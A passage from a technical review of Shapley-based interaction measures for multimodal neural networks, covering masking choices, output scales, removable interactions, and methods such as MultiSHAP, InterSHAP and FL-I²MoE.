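At (1, 0), this is 2 for a baseline of (0, 1) and 0 for the other three. Marginal masking averages over the four baselines, which gives ½. Over all the inputs, a baseline of (0, 0) finds an interaction only at (1, 1), where it is −2. Marginal masking finds one of the same size everywhere, +½ where the bits differ and −½ where they match. (The negative sign for matching bits arises because F is the score for "different".)

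A baseline of (½, ½) would also give +½ at (1, 0), but only if the network's output follows a + b − 2ab for inputs between 0 and 1. A network trained only on zeros and ones could output anything at ½. A black image has a similar problem as a baseline. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that tends to answer "dog" when many pixels are black, so the measured effect of blacking out parts of a dog photograph would partly reflect that tendency.

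### Pairs the network never saw

Marginal masking inserts real values, but it can combine them into inputs that don't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the marital status "never married" can be paired with the relationship "husband". With two modalities, masking can pair one patient's slide with another patient's gene profile, a combination that may be biologically impossible. Researchers call the region where real data lie the *data manifold*, and inputs outside it *off-manifold*.

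Training doesn't constrain what a network does with such inputs. In Janzing and colleagues' example, where the second bit always copies the first, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur. Three different models can agree on both:

| Model | Output on (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Marginal interaction at (1, 1) | Conditional interaction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | −½ |
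| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +½ | −½ |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −½ | −½ |

No test on real data could tell these three models apart, but marginal masking shows no interaction in one, synergy in another and redundancy in the third. The results differ because the second difference under marginal masking is ½ minus half the sum of the outputs on the two pairs that never occur. If the aim is to know what the function computes, all three results are correct, since the functions do differ, but they don't describe anything the network does with real patients.

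Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often such inputs spoil an explanation. They generated samples of 20 numbers, each a noisy reading of one hidden bit. In the 1% of samples that were outliers, the first five numbers followed the opposite bit. A tree-based outlier detector identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five numbers the five largest Shapley values. With marginal masking, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. These errors arose because splicing numbers from two ordinary samples can produce readings that disagree, which the detector had learned to flag. Conditional masking made far fewer errors.

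### Manipulating the explanation

If an explanation depends on inputs that never occur, someone can change the explanation without changing any real prediction. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe how Slack and colleagues did this in 2020 with models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as racial background. After Slack and colleagues altered the models' outputs only on unrealistic inputs, the attribute received no credit in the Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, still lists this weakness for SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and LIME, another method that tests a model on altered inputs.

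Frye and colleagues produced a similar result by fine-tuning. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network's predictions matched the old one's for 98.5% of the data. With marginal masking, the Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while conditional masking gave similar explanations for both networks. The new network could still use sex indirectly, since other census answers largely reveal it.

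These demonstrations concern single inputs, but the interaction index uses the same value function and has the same weakness. In the table above, any outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1) that sum to 1 make the marginal interaction zero. A developer who wanted a network to appear additive could train it to behave additively on mismatched pairs without changing its behaviour on real pairs.

Researchers disagree about whether conditional masking prevents this. Frye and colleagues and Taufiq and colleagues treat it as safe because it evaluates the network only on realistic inputs. Yeh and colleagues argue that even an exact calculation can be manipulated where data are sparse. A combination of input values can be very rare overall but common among samples that share one unusual value. When conditional masking is used to explain one of those samples, the rare combination gets a large weight, even though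 changing the network's output for that combination would barely affect test accuracy.

### What the replacement does to a measured score

Swift and colleagues tested the effect of masking in their study of glioma, a type of brain tumour. Their score is InterSHAP, which expresses the interaction as a percentage of the model's measured behaviour. They replaced the absent modality at the output of its encoder, where each modality is a list of 2,048 numbers. For one of their four networks, which uses attention between the modalities, the results were:

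| Replacement for the absent modality | InterSHAP |
|---|---|
| Average over the dataset | 3.03% |
| Values shuffled between patients | 3.51% |
| Zeros | 12.13% |

Switching to zeros for the absent modality quadrupled the interaction score, a larger change than the difference between any two of the four networks. Swift and colleagues conclude that zeros moved the inputs off the data manifold, and they advise checking high interaction scores in other work for the same effect.

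That may be right, but zeros can inflate the percentage even if the network behaves smoothly. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, both inputs average 5, and a patient has 6 for each. With the average as the baseline, the main effects are 1.5 each and the interaction is 0.1, or 3% of the total. With zeros, the main effects are 6 each and the interaction is 3.6, or 23%. The interaction is proportional to the product of the two inputs' distances from the baseline, so it grows faster than the main effects as those distances increase. The glioma slides' features came from ResNet-50, an image network whose pooled features are never negative, so their average is probably well above zero.

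Averages and shuffling gave similar results, which suggests that the choice between them matters little. Their agreement is weaker evidence that off-manifold inputs are harmless, because both methods can produce such inputs. Shuffling pairs one patient's slide with another's genes, and an average of many patients' features may resemble no patient. Swift and colleagues did not test conditional masking.

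Random replacements can also add noise. Wenderoth and colleagues applied InterSHAP to a function that uses only one of two modalities, so the correct score is zero. The score for the whole dataset was zero, but the scores of individual samples averaged 1.8%. They attributed this to masking error, which can arise if each of the four scores in the second difference uses a fresh random replacement. For a function g(a), the second difference is exactly zero if the same replacement is used throughout. With separate replacements a′ and a″, it is g(a′) − g(a″), which averages out over many samples but not for a single sample.

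### The case for conditional masking

The main argument for conditional masking is that it tests the network only on inputs like those it was trained on. Frye and colleagues describe testing it on other inputs as "garbage-in-garbage-out". They also argue that two models with identical predictions on real data should get identical explanations, which conditional masking guarantees.

For a very good model, conditional masking has a simple interpretation. If F equals the true probability p(y | a, b) of the label y, then v(a) becomes p(y | a), the best prediction from the first modality alone. The second difference becomes

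p(y | a, b) − p(y | a) − p(y | b) + p(y).

This formula no longer depends on the network, only on properties of the data. Frye and colleagues checked the connection with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted LSD use from survey answers about ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten drugs and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values matched those from conditional masking of the original forest. Conditional masking can therefore replace retraining when the aim is to learn what each modality offers to a good predictor.

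*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends conditional masking for explaining a whole system, where it would be unfair to blame a model for mishandling impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers. It recommends marginal masking for recreating the model's own decision boundary, and adds that users and regulators may also want to know how a deployed model handles impossible cases.

### The case against it

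Janzing and colleagues object that explaining a network is a causal question about how its inputs affect its output. Finding the effect of setting one input requires leaving the others as they were. Conditional masking changes them too, because it treats the input's value as evidence about the others. They conclude that marginal masking is correct in principle, whereas Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, had presented it as an easier-to-compute approximation to conditional masking.

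Fumagalli and colleagues illustrated the objection by fitting a model to four Gaussian inputs, when the target depended on only three. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional masking gave all four inputs equally large effects when each was considered alone, including the one the target did not depend on.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional masking depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their average values one after another in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from marginal masking, so that ranking was more useful to an applicant who wants to lower the predicted risk. They then used real gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of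 1,000 genes. The ranking from conditional masking recovered more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one of them. However, they could also spread the credit without conditional masking by using a linear model that shares weight among correlated inputs.

Both experiments used linear models, where the true interaction is zero, so they don't test interaction scores directly. Whether a trained network adds its modalities or combines them is a question about that particular network, so it is closer to the loan case.

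The practical obstacle is that nobody knows the conditional distribution. The simplest estimate averages the network's outputs over samples that share the present value. In multimodal data, nearly every photograph and every gene profile occurs only once, so the only match is the sample itself. Then v(a), v(b) and v(both) all equal F(a, b), and the second difference is

F − F − F + average = −(F − average).

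Any network, additive or not, would show a redundancy as large as the whole rise in its score. A popular remedy is to train a second network to predict the first one's output from partial inputs, but Yeh and colleagues prove that this produces the same estimate if the second network is flexible enough and unconstrained. Sampling from an estimated distribution avoids the problem but can require 10 to 100 runs of the network for each score.

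Newer estimates make different compromises. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) draws replacements from the samples whose present inputs are most similar. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables of data. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for data that vary over space and time, adds a generative model based on flow matching, a technique that gradually turns random noise into realistic samples. The paper warns that all such replacements are imperfect because they depend on learning or assumptions. To replace a photograph paired with a caption, a model would have to generate the range of photographs that could plausibly accompany the caption, and any error in that range would affect the interaction score.

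### Attempts to combine the two

Yeh and colleagues proposed multiplying the network's output by the probability density of the masked input, so that unrealistic inputs count for little:

v(S) = F(x_S, b_−S) · p(x_S, b_−S).

Taufiq and colleagues object that this method explains the product of the model F and the density p, not F itself. If the two inputs are independent standard Gaussians and F = exp(x₁²/2), the product F · p doesn't depend on x₁, so x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only input F uses. The problem is worse for interactions. A network that always outputs 1 has no interactions, but its v(S) equals the density, which isn't additive. For the same two inputs, the second difference of v at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) is about 0.025.

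Taufiq and colleagues' proposal, ManifoldShap, starts from marginal masking and uses a separate classifier to identify and discard unrealistic combinations. This prevents manipulation through those inputs, and in their experiments ManifoldShap was less sensitive to correlations than conditional masking. But discarding combinations brings back some of the dependence. With the copied bits, only matching pairs remain, so the method gives −½ for all three models in the table, including the one that ignores x₂.

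In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) accept conditional masking and try to separate synergy from redundancy afterwards, using the covariance between the interaction term and the network's output over the whole dataset. A positive covariance indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. For F = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is −2.88, which correctly indicates redundancy even though the interaction is positive for some inputs and negative for others. With a correlation of −0.8 it is +0.32, so the same additive model would count as synergistic. The covariance gives a single sign for the whole dataset, but it can't establish whether the network is additive.

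*GRANITE*, by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), divides the data into regions where marginal and conditional masking agree. The two differ only where the distribution of the absent input depends on the present one, so the method looks for groups where that dependence is weak. In one example, the model is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is either 1 or −1 and x₄ tends to be close to x₃. Across all the data, conditional masking gives x₄ some of the credit for x₃. Among samples with x₃ = 1, x₃ is constant, so both kinds of masking give x₄ the same effect.

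Dividing the data into regions can also hide the interaction that a user wants to measure. If a region contains only samples with x₂ = 1, the term 3x₁x₂ becomes 3x₁, which is a main effect rather than an interaction. A study of synergy would need regions in which the modalities depend less on each other but both still vary.

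## Which model output is scored

After replacing the absent modality, the analyst chooses which of the network's outputs to use as the score. A classifier's score can be a logit or a probability, and a survival model's can be a log-risk, a risk or a five-year survival probability. The choice matters because a model that is additive on one of these scales is usually not additive on another.

### The same model in logits and probabilities

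Take a model whose logit rises by 2 for each modality present. In logits, its second difference is always zero. In probabilities, it depends on where the logit starts:

| Logit with neither | Probability with neither | With either one | With both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

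The same additive model appears synergistic in the top row and redundant in the bottom one because of the *sigmoid*, the S-shaped curve that turns a logit into a probability. The curve gets steeper up to 50% and flatter after that, so a second logit step of 2 raises the probability more than the first in the lower half and less in the upper half. If both modalities move the logit in the same direction, the interaction's sign depends on the midpoint between the logit with neither modality and the logit with both. The interaction is positive if that midpoint is below zero and negative if it is above. If the modalities move the logit in opposite directions, the signs reverse.

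A rare class usually starts from a low probability, so scoring probabilities tends to make the modalities look synergistic for that class. Wenderoth and colleagues, who score probabilities, found that a network for classifying blood-forming cells relied on interactions mainly for the rare cell types. Some of that difference between rare and common types may come from the sigmoid.

Probabilities can also hide synergy. If the logits are 0 with neither modality, 4 with either one and 12 with both, the second difference is +4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.982, 0.982 and 0.99999, so their second difference is −0.46. However, an additive model would reach a logit of 8 with both modalities, a probability of 0.9997, so the synergy in the logits hardly affects the prediction.

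### Risks, hazards and survival

A survival model predicts when an event such as death will happen. The *hazard* is the rate of the event at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. In the widely used Cox model, the hazard is a baseline rate multiplied by the exponential of a log-risk. Suppose a slide adds 0.4 to the log-risk, a gene profile adds 0.6, and the two simply add. The interaction in the log-risk is zero, but after exponentiation it is

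e^1.0 − e^0.4 − e^0.6 + e^0 = 2.718 − 1.492 − 1.822 + 1 ≈ 0.40,

which is almost a quarter of the total rise in risk. For an additive log-risk starting at zero, this second difference always equals (e^g − 1)(e^h − 1), where g and h are the two contributions. It is positive whenever both modalities raise the risk or both lower it.

The example from Swift and colleagues has the same two contributions plus a true interaction of 0.05. Exponentiating the output raises the interaction to 0.54, of which 0.40 would appear even if the network only added the two contributions. In their glioma study, they score the log-risk because the exponential would mix the Cox model's multiplicative form with whatever the network had learned.

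Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove that a Cox model with a linear log-risk and independent inputs has interactions in both its hazard and its survival probability. They recommend the log-hazard as the scale that shows the model's own interactions.

In a Cox model, a patient's survival probability is the baseline survival probability raised to the power of the exponentiated log-risk. With the same contributions of 0.4 and 0.6, the second difference in survival probability is −0.03 when baseline survival is 90% and +0.06 when it has fallen to 30%. The sign therefore changes during follow-up, even though the log-risk does not depend on time.

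More generally, if two additive contributions push the log-risk in the same direction, their interaction in survival probability is negative as long as all four probabilities are above 1/e, about 37%. In a model of eye cancer, Langbein and colleagues found a negative interaction between a small tumour and a low rate of cell division, although each raised predicted survival. They suggest that the two are redundant, which may be true, but the survival scale could produce the same sign without any redundancy in the log-hazard.

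The problem also occurs outside Cox models. Langbein and colleagues examined a non-Cox network that predicts breast cancer survival from slides and clinical records. For one patient, they scored both the probability of surviving to 4.24 years and the probability of dying at that time. The effects had opposite signs, as expected, but the pattern of interactions also changed, particularly among the image patches.

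### The outputs that studies use

A **logit** has no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't saturate. A switch in the predicted class doesn't matter either, as long as all four scores are for the same class. For question answering, *MultiSHAP* uses the logit of one answer, which is the predicted answer in the paper's text but the correct answer in its formula. These differ whenever the model is wrong. In one example, the model answers "orange" instead of "white" when asked about the top of a bottle, and the question interacts positively with colourful objects elsewhere in the picture. The paper concludes that these interactions contributed to the mistake. That is right if the score is for "orange", but if it is for "white", the interactions supported the correct answer.

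With three or more classes, the network computes one raw score (also called a logit) per class, and only the differences between these scores affect the probabilities. Adding the product ab to every raw score would therefore give every class an interaction without changing any prediction. Scoring the difference between two classes' raw scores avoids this.

Marginal masking can also create an interaction if probabilities are averaged and then converted to logits, because the logit of an average probability generally differs from the average logit. Suppose the logit is a + b, where a and b are independently 2 or −2 with equal chance. At (2, 2), the average logit is 0 with both inputs masked, 2 with either one masked and 4 with neither masked, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Averaging probabilities instead gives 0, 1.05 and 4 for the same cases, and the interaction becomes 4 − 1.05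 − 1.05 + 0 = 1.9. The network's logits therefore have to be saved before averaging.

**Class probabilities** saturate at 0 and 1. They also sum to 1 over the classes, so their second differences, which measure interaction, sum to zero over the classes. If the modalities interact positively for one class, they must interact negatively for at least one other.

InterSHAP scores the highest class probability. Wenderoth and colleagues chose it because it determines the prediction and doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. But masking a modality can change which class has the highest probability. The score can either track the class predicted with both modalities or use the highest class for each masked input. In the middle row of the table, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.119, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.881, and their second difference is zero. If the highest class is used each time, the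 first score becomes 0.881, the probability of "no", and the interaction becomes +0.76. The model is additive in both its logits and its probabilities here, so this interaction comes entirely from the change of class.

Wenderoth and colleagues appear to have kept the class fixed, at least in their charts of the cell data. One of the four cell types has an average starting probability of 0.007, which would be impossible if they had scored the most probable class each time, because the highest of four probabilities is at least 0.25. Keeping the class fixed removes the effect of switching classes but not the effect of saturation.

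For matching pictures with captions, *MultiSHAP* uses **cosine similarity**. The network turns the picture and the caption into lists of numbers, u and v, each scaled to length 1. Their similarity is u·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. If masking replaces the whole picture or caption with a fixed u₀ or v₀, the second difference is

(u − u₀)·(v − v₀).

The interaction between picture and caption is rarely zero, and a useful matching model needs one, because an additive score would rank the captions in the same order for every picture. Finding an interaction therefore shows little more than that the model matches pictures with captions. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and near that limit it changes little as the angle between the embeddings u and v shrinks. It involves no predicted class, and a change in which caption ranks first doesn't alter the score of a given pair.

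All these outputs describe the prediction itself; accuracy and loss also require the correct label.

### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Statisticians debated scale long before anyone measured interactions in neural networks. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction *removable* if some monotone (order-preserving) transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. The logarithm removes the interaction of 0.40 in the Cox example.

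Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, applied this idea to memory research. Experiments measure how often people remember something, but theories are usually about how much information they have stored, and how the two are related is often unknown. If recall drops faster in one condition than in another, stored information might drop faster, equally fast or more slowly in that condition. Loftus concluded that when the relationship is known only to be monotone, the only interactions safe to interpret are *crossover* interactions, in which one factor's effect changes direction depending on the other.

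XOR is a crossover interaction because turning on the first bit raises the score if the second bit is off and lowers it if the second bit is on. No monotone rescaling can reverse one of these changes without reversing the other.

For two modalities, the Shapley values provide a simple test of whether rescaling can remove the interaction. A modality's Shapley value is the average of its contributions with and without the other modality, and half the second difference is half the gap between those contributions. The two contributions have opposite signs exactly when half the second difference is larger in size than the Shapley value. If half the second difference is smaller in size than both Shapley values, rescaling can remove the interaction. In the glioma example, half the second difference is 0.025, far below the Shapley values of 0.425 and 0.625. Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2014), in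 *Buy three but get only two*, state a matching rule for experiments with two factors at two levels, that the smallest of the two main effects and the interaction is always uninterpretable.

A borderline case arises when a modality has no effect in one context. If the model scores 0 with neither modality, 0 with each alone and 1 with both, no monotone transformation makes the modalities' effects additive. But if each modality alone scores 0.01 instead of 0, a transformation can turn the four scores into 0, 1, 1 and 2. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) puts such cases in a separate category because researchers can rarely establish from data that an effect is exactly zero, especially when performance is near its floor or ceiling. The paper classifies 66 significant interactions from one year of *Psychology and Aging* and finds only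 four that were clearly non-removable.

For a network, the transformation must also work for every input at once, which is much harder than making four scores add. Suppose a model gives these scores to three images and three texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Image 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Scores rise along every row and down every column, so there are no crossovers, and an increasing transformation can make the scores for any two images and any two texts additive. But no single increasing transformation works for the whole table. Suppose the transformed scores were g(image) + h(text). Image 1 with text 2 scores 3 and image 2 with text 1 scores 2, so g₁ + h₂ > g₂ + h₁. Image 2 with text 3 scores 7 and image 3 with text 2 scores 6, so g₂ + h₃ > g₃ + h₂. Adding these inequalities gives g₁ + h₃ > g₃ + h₁, but image 1 with text 3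 scores 4, while image 3 with text 1 scores 5. An interaction that looks removable in each sample can therefore be non-removable in the network.

### The case for and against a natural scale

One position is that only non-removable interactions should count as interactions. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a reason to take this seriously. If two factors both affect a risk, their effects cannot be both additive and multiplicative, so they always interact on at least one of these scales. In one study, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.50% with both. The second difference is +2.99 percentage points, so the interaction is positive when measured in risks. But smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, while both together multiply it by 41,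 less than the product of about 53, so the interaction is negative when measured in log risks.

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is a single proper scale for researchers to find and use. A model of reaction times might provide a scale for the quality of the evidence a person is using, but that quality may itself depend nonlinearly on the firing of neurons. Evidence quality and neural firing each have a meaningful scale, and an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on the other.

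Berrington de González and Cox object that accepting only non-removable interactions would limit them to reversals of effect and overlook important interactions. In the fever-and-cough model, for example, each symptom doubles the model's average score, so taking the logarithm removes the interaction, even though the model gives a high score only when both symptoms are present.

Independent evidence can also support the choice of scale. Birnbaum (1974) asked people to rate how likeable a person described by two adjectives would be. Rescaling the ratings could have removed the interactions between adjectives, so Birnbaum tested the rating scale separately, using judgments of differences in likeability, and concluded that the interactions were real.

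In medicine, the choice of scale often depends on the decision being made. VanderWeele and Knol discuss factor V Leiden, a genetic mutation that raises the risk of blood clots about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor with or without the mutation, so there is almost no interaction on the ratio scale. But multiplying a sevenfold risk by that factor adds far more clots than multiplying the ordinary risk. A woman deciding whether to take contraceptives needs to know the difference in risk, even if the logarithm gives a simpler model.

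A trained network is an easier case than memory or disease because anyone with access to it can see how it computes its output. If it combines the modalities into a single logit and then applies a sigmoid, the sigmoid adds no information about how they relate. The logit is then the natural scale for testing whether the network adds its modalities, as the log-risk is in a Cox model. But a late-fusion model that averages two separate probabilities is additive in probability. If it scores 0.5 with neither modality, 0.7 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, converting these scores to logits creates an interaction of +0.5.

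An interaction in the predicted probability is still worth knowing when users care about that probability, even if the sigmoid produces all of it. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative interactions in epidemiology. The equivalent for a classifier is reporting the second difference in both logits and probabilities, which requires no additional runs of the network.

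## Whole modalities or image patches and words as the players

The players can be whole modalities. A model of images and text then has two players, and the index is a single number for how much the image and the text interact. The players can also be smaller pieces, such as square image patches and single words. There are then dozens or hundreds of players, and each pair gets its own number, which shows which patches and words interact.

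With two modalities as players and a fixed replacement for missing inputs, computing the index requires four runs of the network per sample. Swift and colleagues needed 2,300 runs for the 575 patients in their glioma study, which took about three minutes on one graphics card. A third modality would double the number of runs. They considered using patches of the slides as players but dropped the idea because each patient would require more than 50,000 runs. Computing the exact index for 49 patches and ten words requires 2⁵⁹ scores, so studies that use patches and words as players estimate it from a random sample of sets.

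### Can separately trained encoders hide an interaction?

Swift and colleagues masked each modality after its encoder by replacing the *embedding*, the list of numbers the encoder produces. They suggest that the encoders, which they trained separately, may have absorbed interactions before the fusion stage. If so, a score of 3% might provide little evidence about the network as a whole.

With marginal masking, this can't happen. Let e₁ be an encoder that sees only the slide a, e₂ an encoder that sees only the gene profile b, and H the fusion network:

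F(a, b) = H(e₁(a), e₂(b)).

Replacing slide a with another patient's slide a′ gives the score H(e₁(a′), e₂(b)), and so does replacing the embedding of a with the embedding of a′. Each of the four scores in the second difference is likewise the same whether inputs or embeddings are replaced, so the measured interaction is also the same. Swift and colleagues, who found 3.51% by shuffling embeddings, would therefore have found the same value by shuffling the slides and gene profiles in the same way.

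Averages don't have this property. Suppose an encoder squares its input, and the inputs are −1 and 1. The average input is 0, and its embedding is 0, but the average embedding is 1. Swift and colleagues obtained 3.03% with average embeddings, and could have obtained a different figure with average inputs.

The argument also holds only if each embedding depends on a single modality. ViLT, a model that answers questions about pictures, runs patches and words through the same Transformer from the first layer. The image positions in its later layers therefore already carry information about the question, so masking has to happen at the input.

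Encoders can still help turn a multiplicative relation into an additive one, but only if the network's output is transformed too. Suppose a patient's risk is the product ab, where a and b are positive. If the encoders produce log a and log b and the fusion network adds them, the score is log a + log b, and the interaction is zero. It is zero because the score is the logarithm of the risk, as in a Cox model, so it is zero at the input level too. If the network outputs ab instead, moving both inputs from 1 to 2 gives a second difference of 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, however the encoders represent a and b.

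This works only for positive numbers. If a and b can have either sign, the product has a crossover interaction, which no order-preserving rescaling can remove.

A separately trained encoder can also discard details that matter only in combination with the other modality. The slide encoder in the glioma study was trained on everyday photographs, and Swift and colleagues averaged its features over all the patches of a slide. These steps could easily have lost a rare cell pattern that mattered only alongside a certain gene. The low score would then be correct for the network but would not show that slides and genes act independently in the disease. Swift and colleagues leave open whether training the encoders and the fusion network together would produce more interaction.

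### A table of patches and words

*MultiSHAP* cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 49 patches and splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It hides a patch by setting its values to zero and a word by putting a mask token in its place. It then estimates the interactions as follows:

1. Pick a random set S of patches and words to leave visible.
2. For each patch and word that are both hidden, score the network on S, on S with the patch, on S with the word, and on S with both.
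3. Compute the second difference and add it to that pair's total.
4. After 128 random sets, divide each pair's total by the number of second differences in it.

Each column of the resulting patch-by-word table is a heat map of the picture for one word. The computation took 70 seconds per sample on a laptop, or almost ten hours for 500 samples.

The procedure doesn't quite match the paper's definition. It leaves out the factor of ½, so its entries are on the scale of the full index. It also picks S uniformly from all sets, which makes each patch or word visible with probability one half and gives the Banzhaf index instead of the Shapley index. With 49 patches and ten words, each pair has 57 other players. About 97% of the sampled contexts contain between 21 and 36 of them, but the Shapley index would give those sizes only 28% of the weight. The paper's text mentions stratifying the sets by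 size, but its published algorithm doesn't do this.

*MultiSHAP* summarises a table by dividing the sum of its positive entries by the sum of the absolute values of all entries. This *synergy ratio* is above 0.5 if the positive entries outweigh the negative ones. It averaged 0.515 on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday pictures, and 0.517 on a set of facial photographs for diagnosing rare genetic diseases. On two datasets for matching captions with pictures, it averaged 0.558 and 0.537.

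These averages are hard to interpret because random noise around zero would also give a ratio of about 0.5. Both members of a pair are hidden in only a quarter of the sets, so each entry averages about 32 second differences. Estimation errors also inflate the sum of absolute values, since errors of opposite sign don't cancel. Using four times as many sets would halve that sum if the entries were pure noise, but would barely change it if the interactions were real. The paper reports how the running time grows with the number of sets but not how the sums change. Still, all the averages are above 0.5, three of them by more than two standard deviations across repeated runs, so there may be a small real excess of positive entries.

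The ratio does not correlate with whether the model is right. In the six question-answering and diagnosis examples, the correct answers had ratios of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.41, and the wrong ones had 0.46, 0.62 and 0.42. The ratio was more consistent for captions. "A baby holding a banana in his right hand" had a ratio of 0.57 with its own picture, while a false caption that put a watermelon in his left hand had 0.47.

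*MultiSHAP* also reports that the ratio is higher for diseases that are easier to recognise from the face. It averaged 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has very distinctive features, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome, the least distinctive. With only three diseases, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

### Conflict or redundancy?

*MultiSHAP* describes negative entries as a sign of "conflict or redundancy", two cases that the second difference can't separate. In one of its examples, a model correctly answers "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture are white, and the word "white" interacts negatively with the white dog. The paper says that this interaction helped by filtering out misleading evidence for "yes". But the score is the logit for "no", and a negative interaction makes it lower than the separate effects would. The white dog and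 the word "white" may have conflicted with the answer or given overlapping support for it, but their interaction didn't push the model towards "no" in either case.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) uses a second score to identify redundancy. Its model, FL-I²MoE, builds on *I2MoE* (2025), which has several small fusion networks called *experts*. For two modalities there are four experts: one for each modality's unique information, one for synergy and one for redundancy. Another network weights each expert's prediction. FL-I²MoE gives the experts a separate embedding for every patch and word, instead of the single embedding per modality used in I2MoE.

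For the synergy expert, Kim and colleagues estimate the Shapley interaction index of each pair. For the redundancy expert, they compare the gain from both features with the larger of the two separate gains. The part of the joint gain that the stronger feature can supply alone is the *base*:

base = max(0, min(joint gain, larger single gain)).

The *span* is the distance between the joint gain and the larger single gain. The redundancy score is base / (1 + span), with both terms averaged over the sampled contexts.

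Five simple cases, each with a single context and a starting score of 0, show what this adds:

| Case | First alone | Second alone | Both | Second difference | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second cancels first | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

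The score separates redundancy from cancellation, as intended. But it gives an irrelevant feature the same score as a redundant one, because it uses only the stronger feature. An important patch would therefore appear redundant with every word that has no effect. Requiring a negative second difference as well would exclude these pairs.

To test the scores, Kim and colleagues took the top 10% of features in each modality, formed pairs across modalities, and erased 5% of the pairs. They compared erasing the highest-scoring pairs with erasing random ones. The datasets were film posters with plot summaries (MM-IMDb), app screenshots with wireframes (ENRICO), and tweets with images (MMHS150K). The results are accuracies in percent, except for the films, where they are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

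| Dataset | Nothing erased | Synergy expert: random pairs | Synergy expert: top pairs | Redundancy expert: random pairs | Redundancy expert: top pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 67.89 | 57.03 | 56.00 | 61.36 | 59.32 |
| ENRICO | 54.79 | 51.37 | 47.95 | 52.40 | 51.71 |
| MMHS150K | 70.04 | 67.96 | 67.98 | 68.39 | 67.45 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that erasing the top pairs always does more damage than erasing random pairs, but for the synergy expert on the tweets it did no more. On the films, erasing the top pairs lost 11.9 points and erasing random pairs lost 10.9. The remaining differences may also come from single features. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more important features had higher interaction scores, so the features in the top pairs were probably more important than those in the random pairs. Each estimate used only four random contexts, and each dataset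 had only one trained model.

Another difficulty is that the synergy scores describe the output of the synergy expert, but the model's synergy may be in other experts. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), by the same group, tested this on artificial data whose labels depended on non-linear combinations such as XOR. The synergy expert received only 16% of the weight, less than the 25% that an equal split among four experts would give it. A training penalty that pushed the experts' internal representations apart raised this to 27%, but the other experts still received most of the weight.

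### Models that compare pictures with captions

CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with captions, encodes each separately and scores the pair by cosine similarity. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* that this score is interactive by design because it multiplies the two embeddings. It is therefore more useful to ask which image patches interact with which words than whether the image and caption interact at all.

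Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, answer it with a method called FIxLIP. They hide random patches and words, record the similarity each time, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula has a constant, a term for each token, and a term for each pair of tokens, including pairs within the picture and within the caption. (They count patches as tokens too.)

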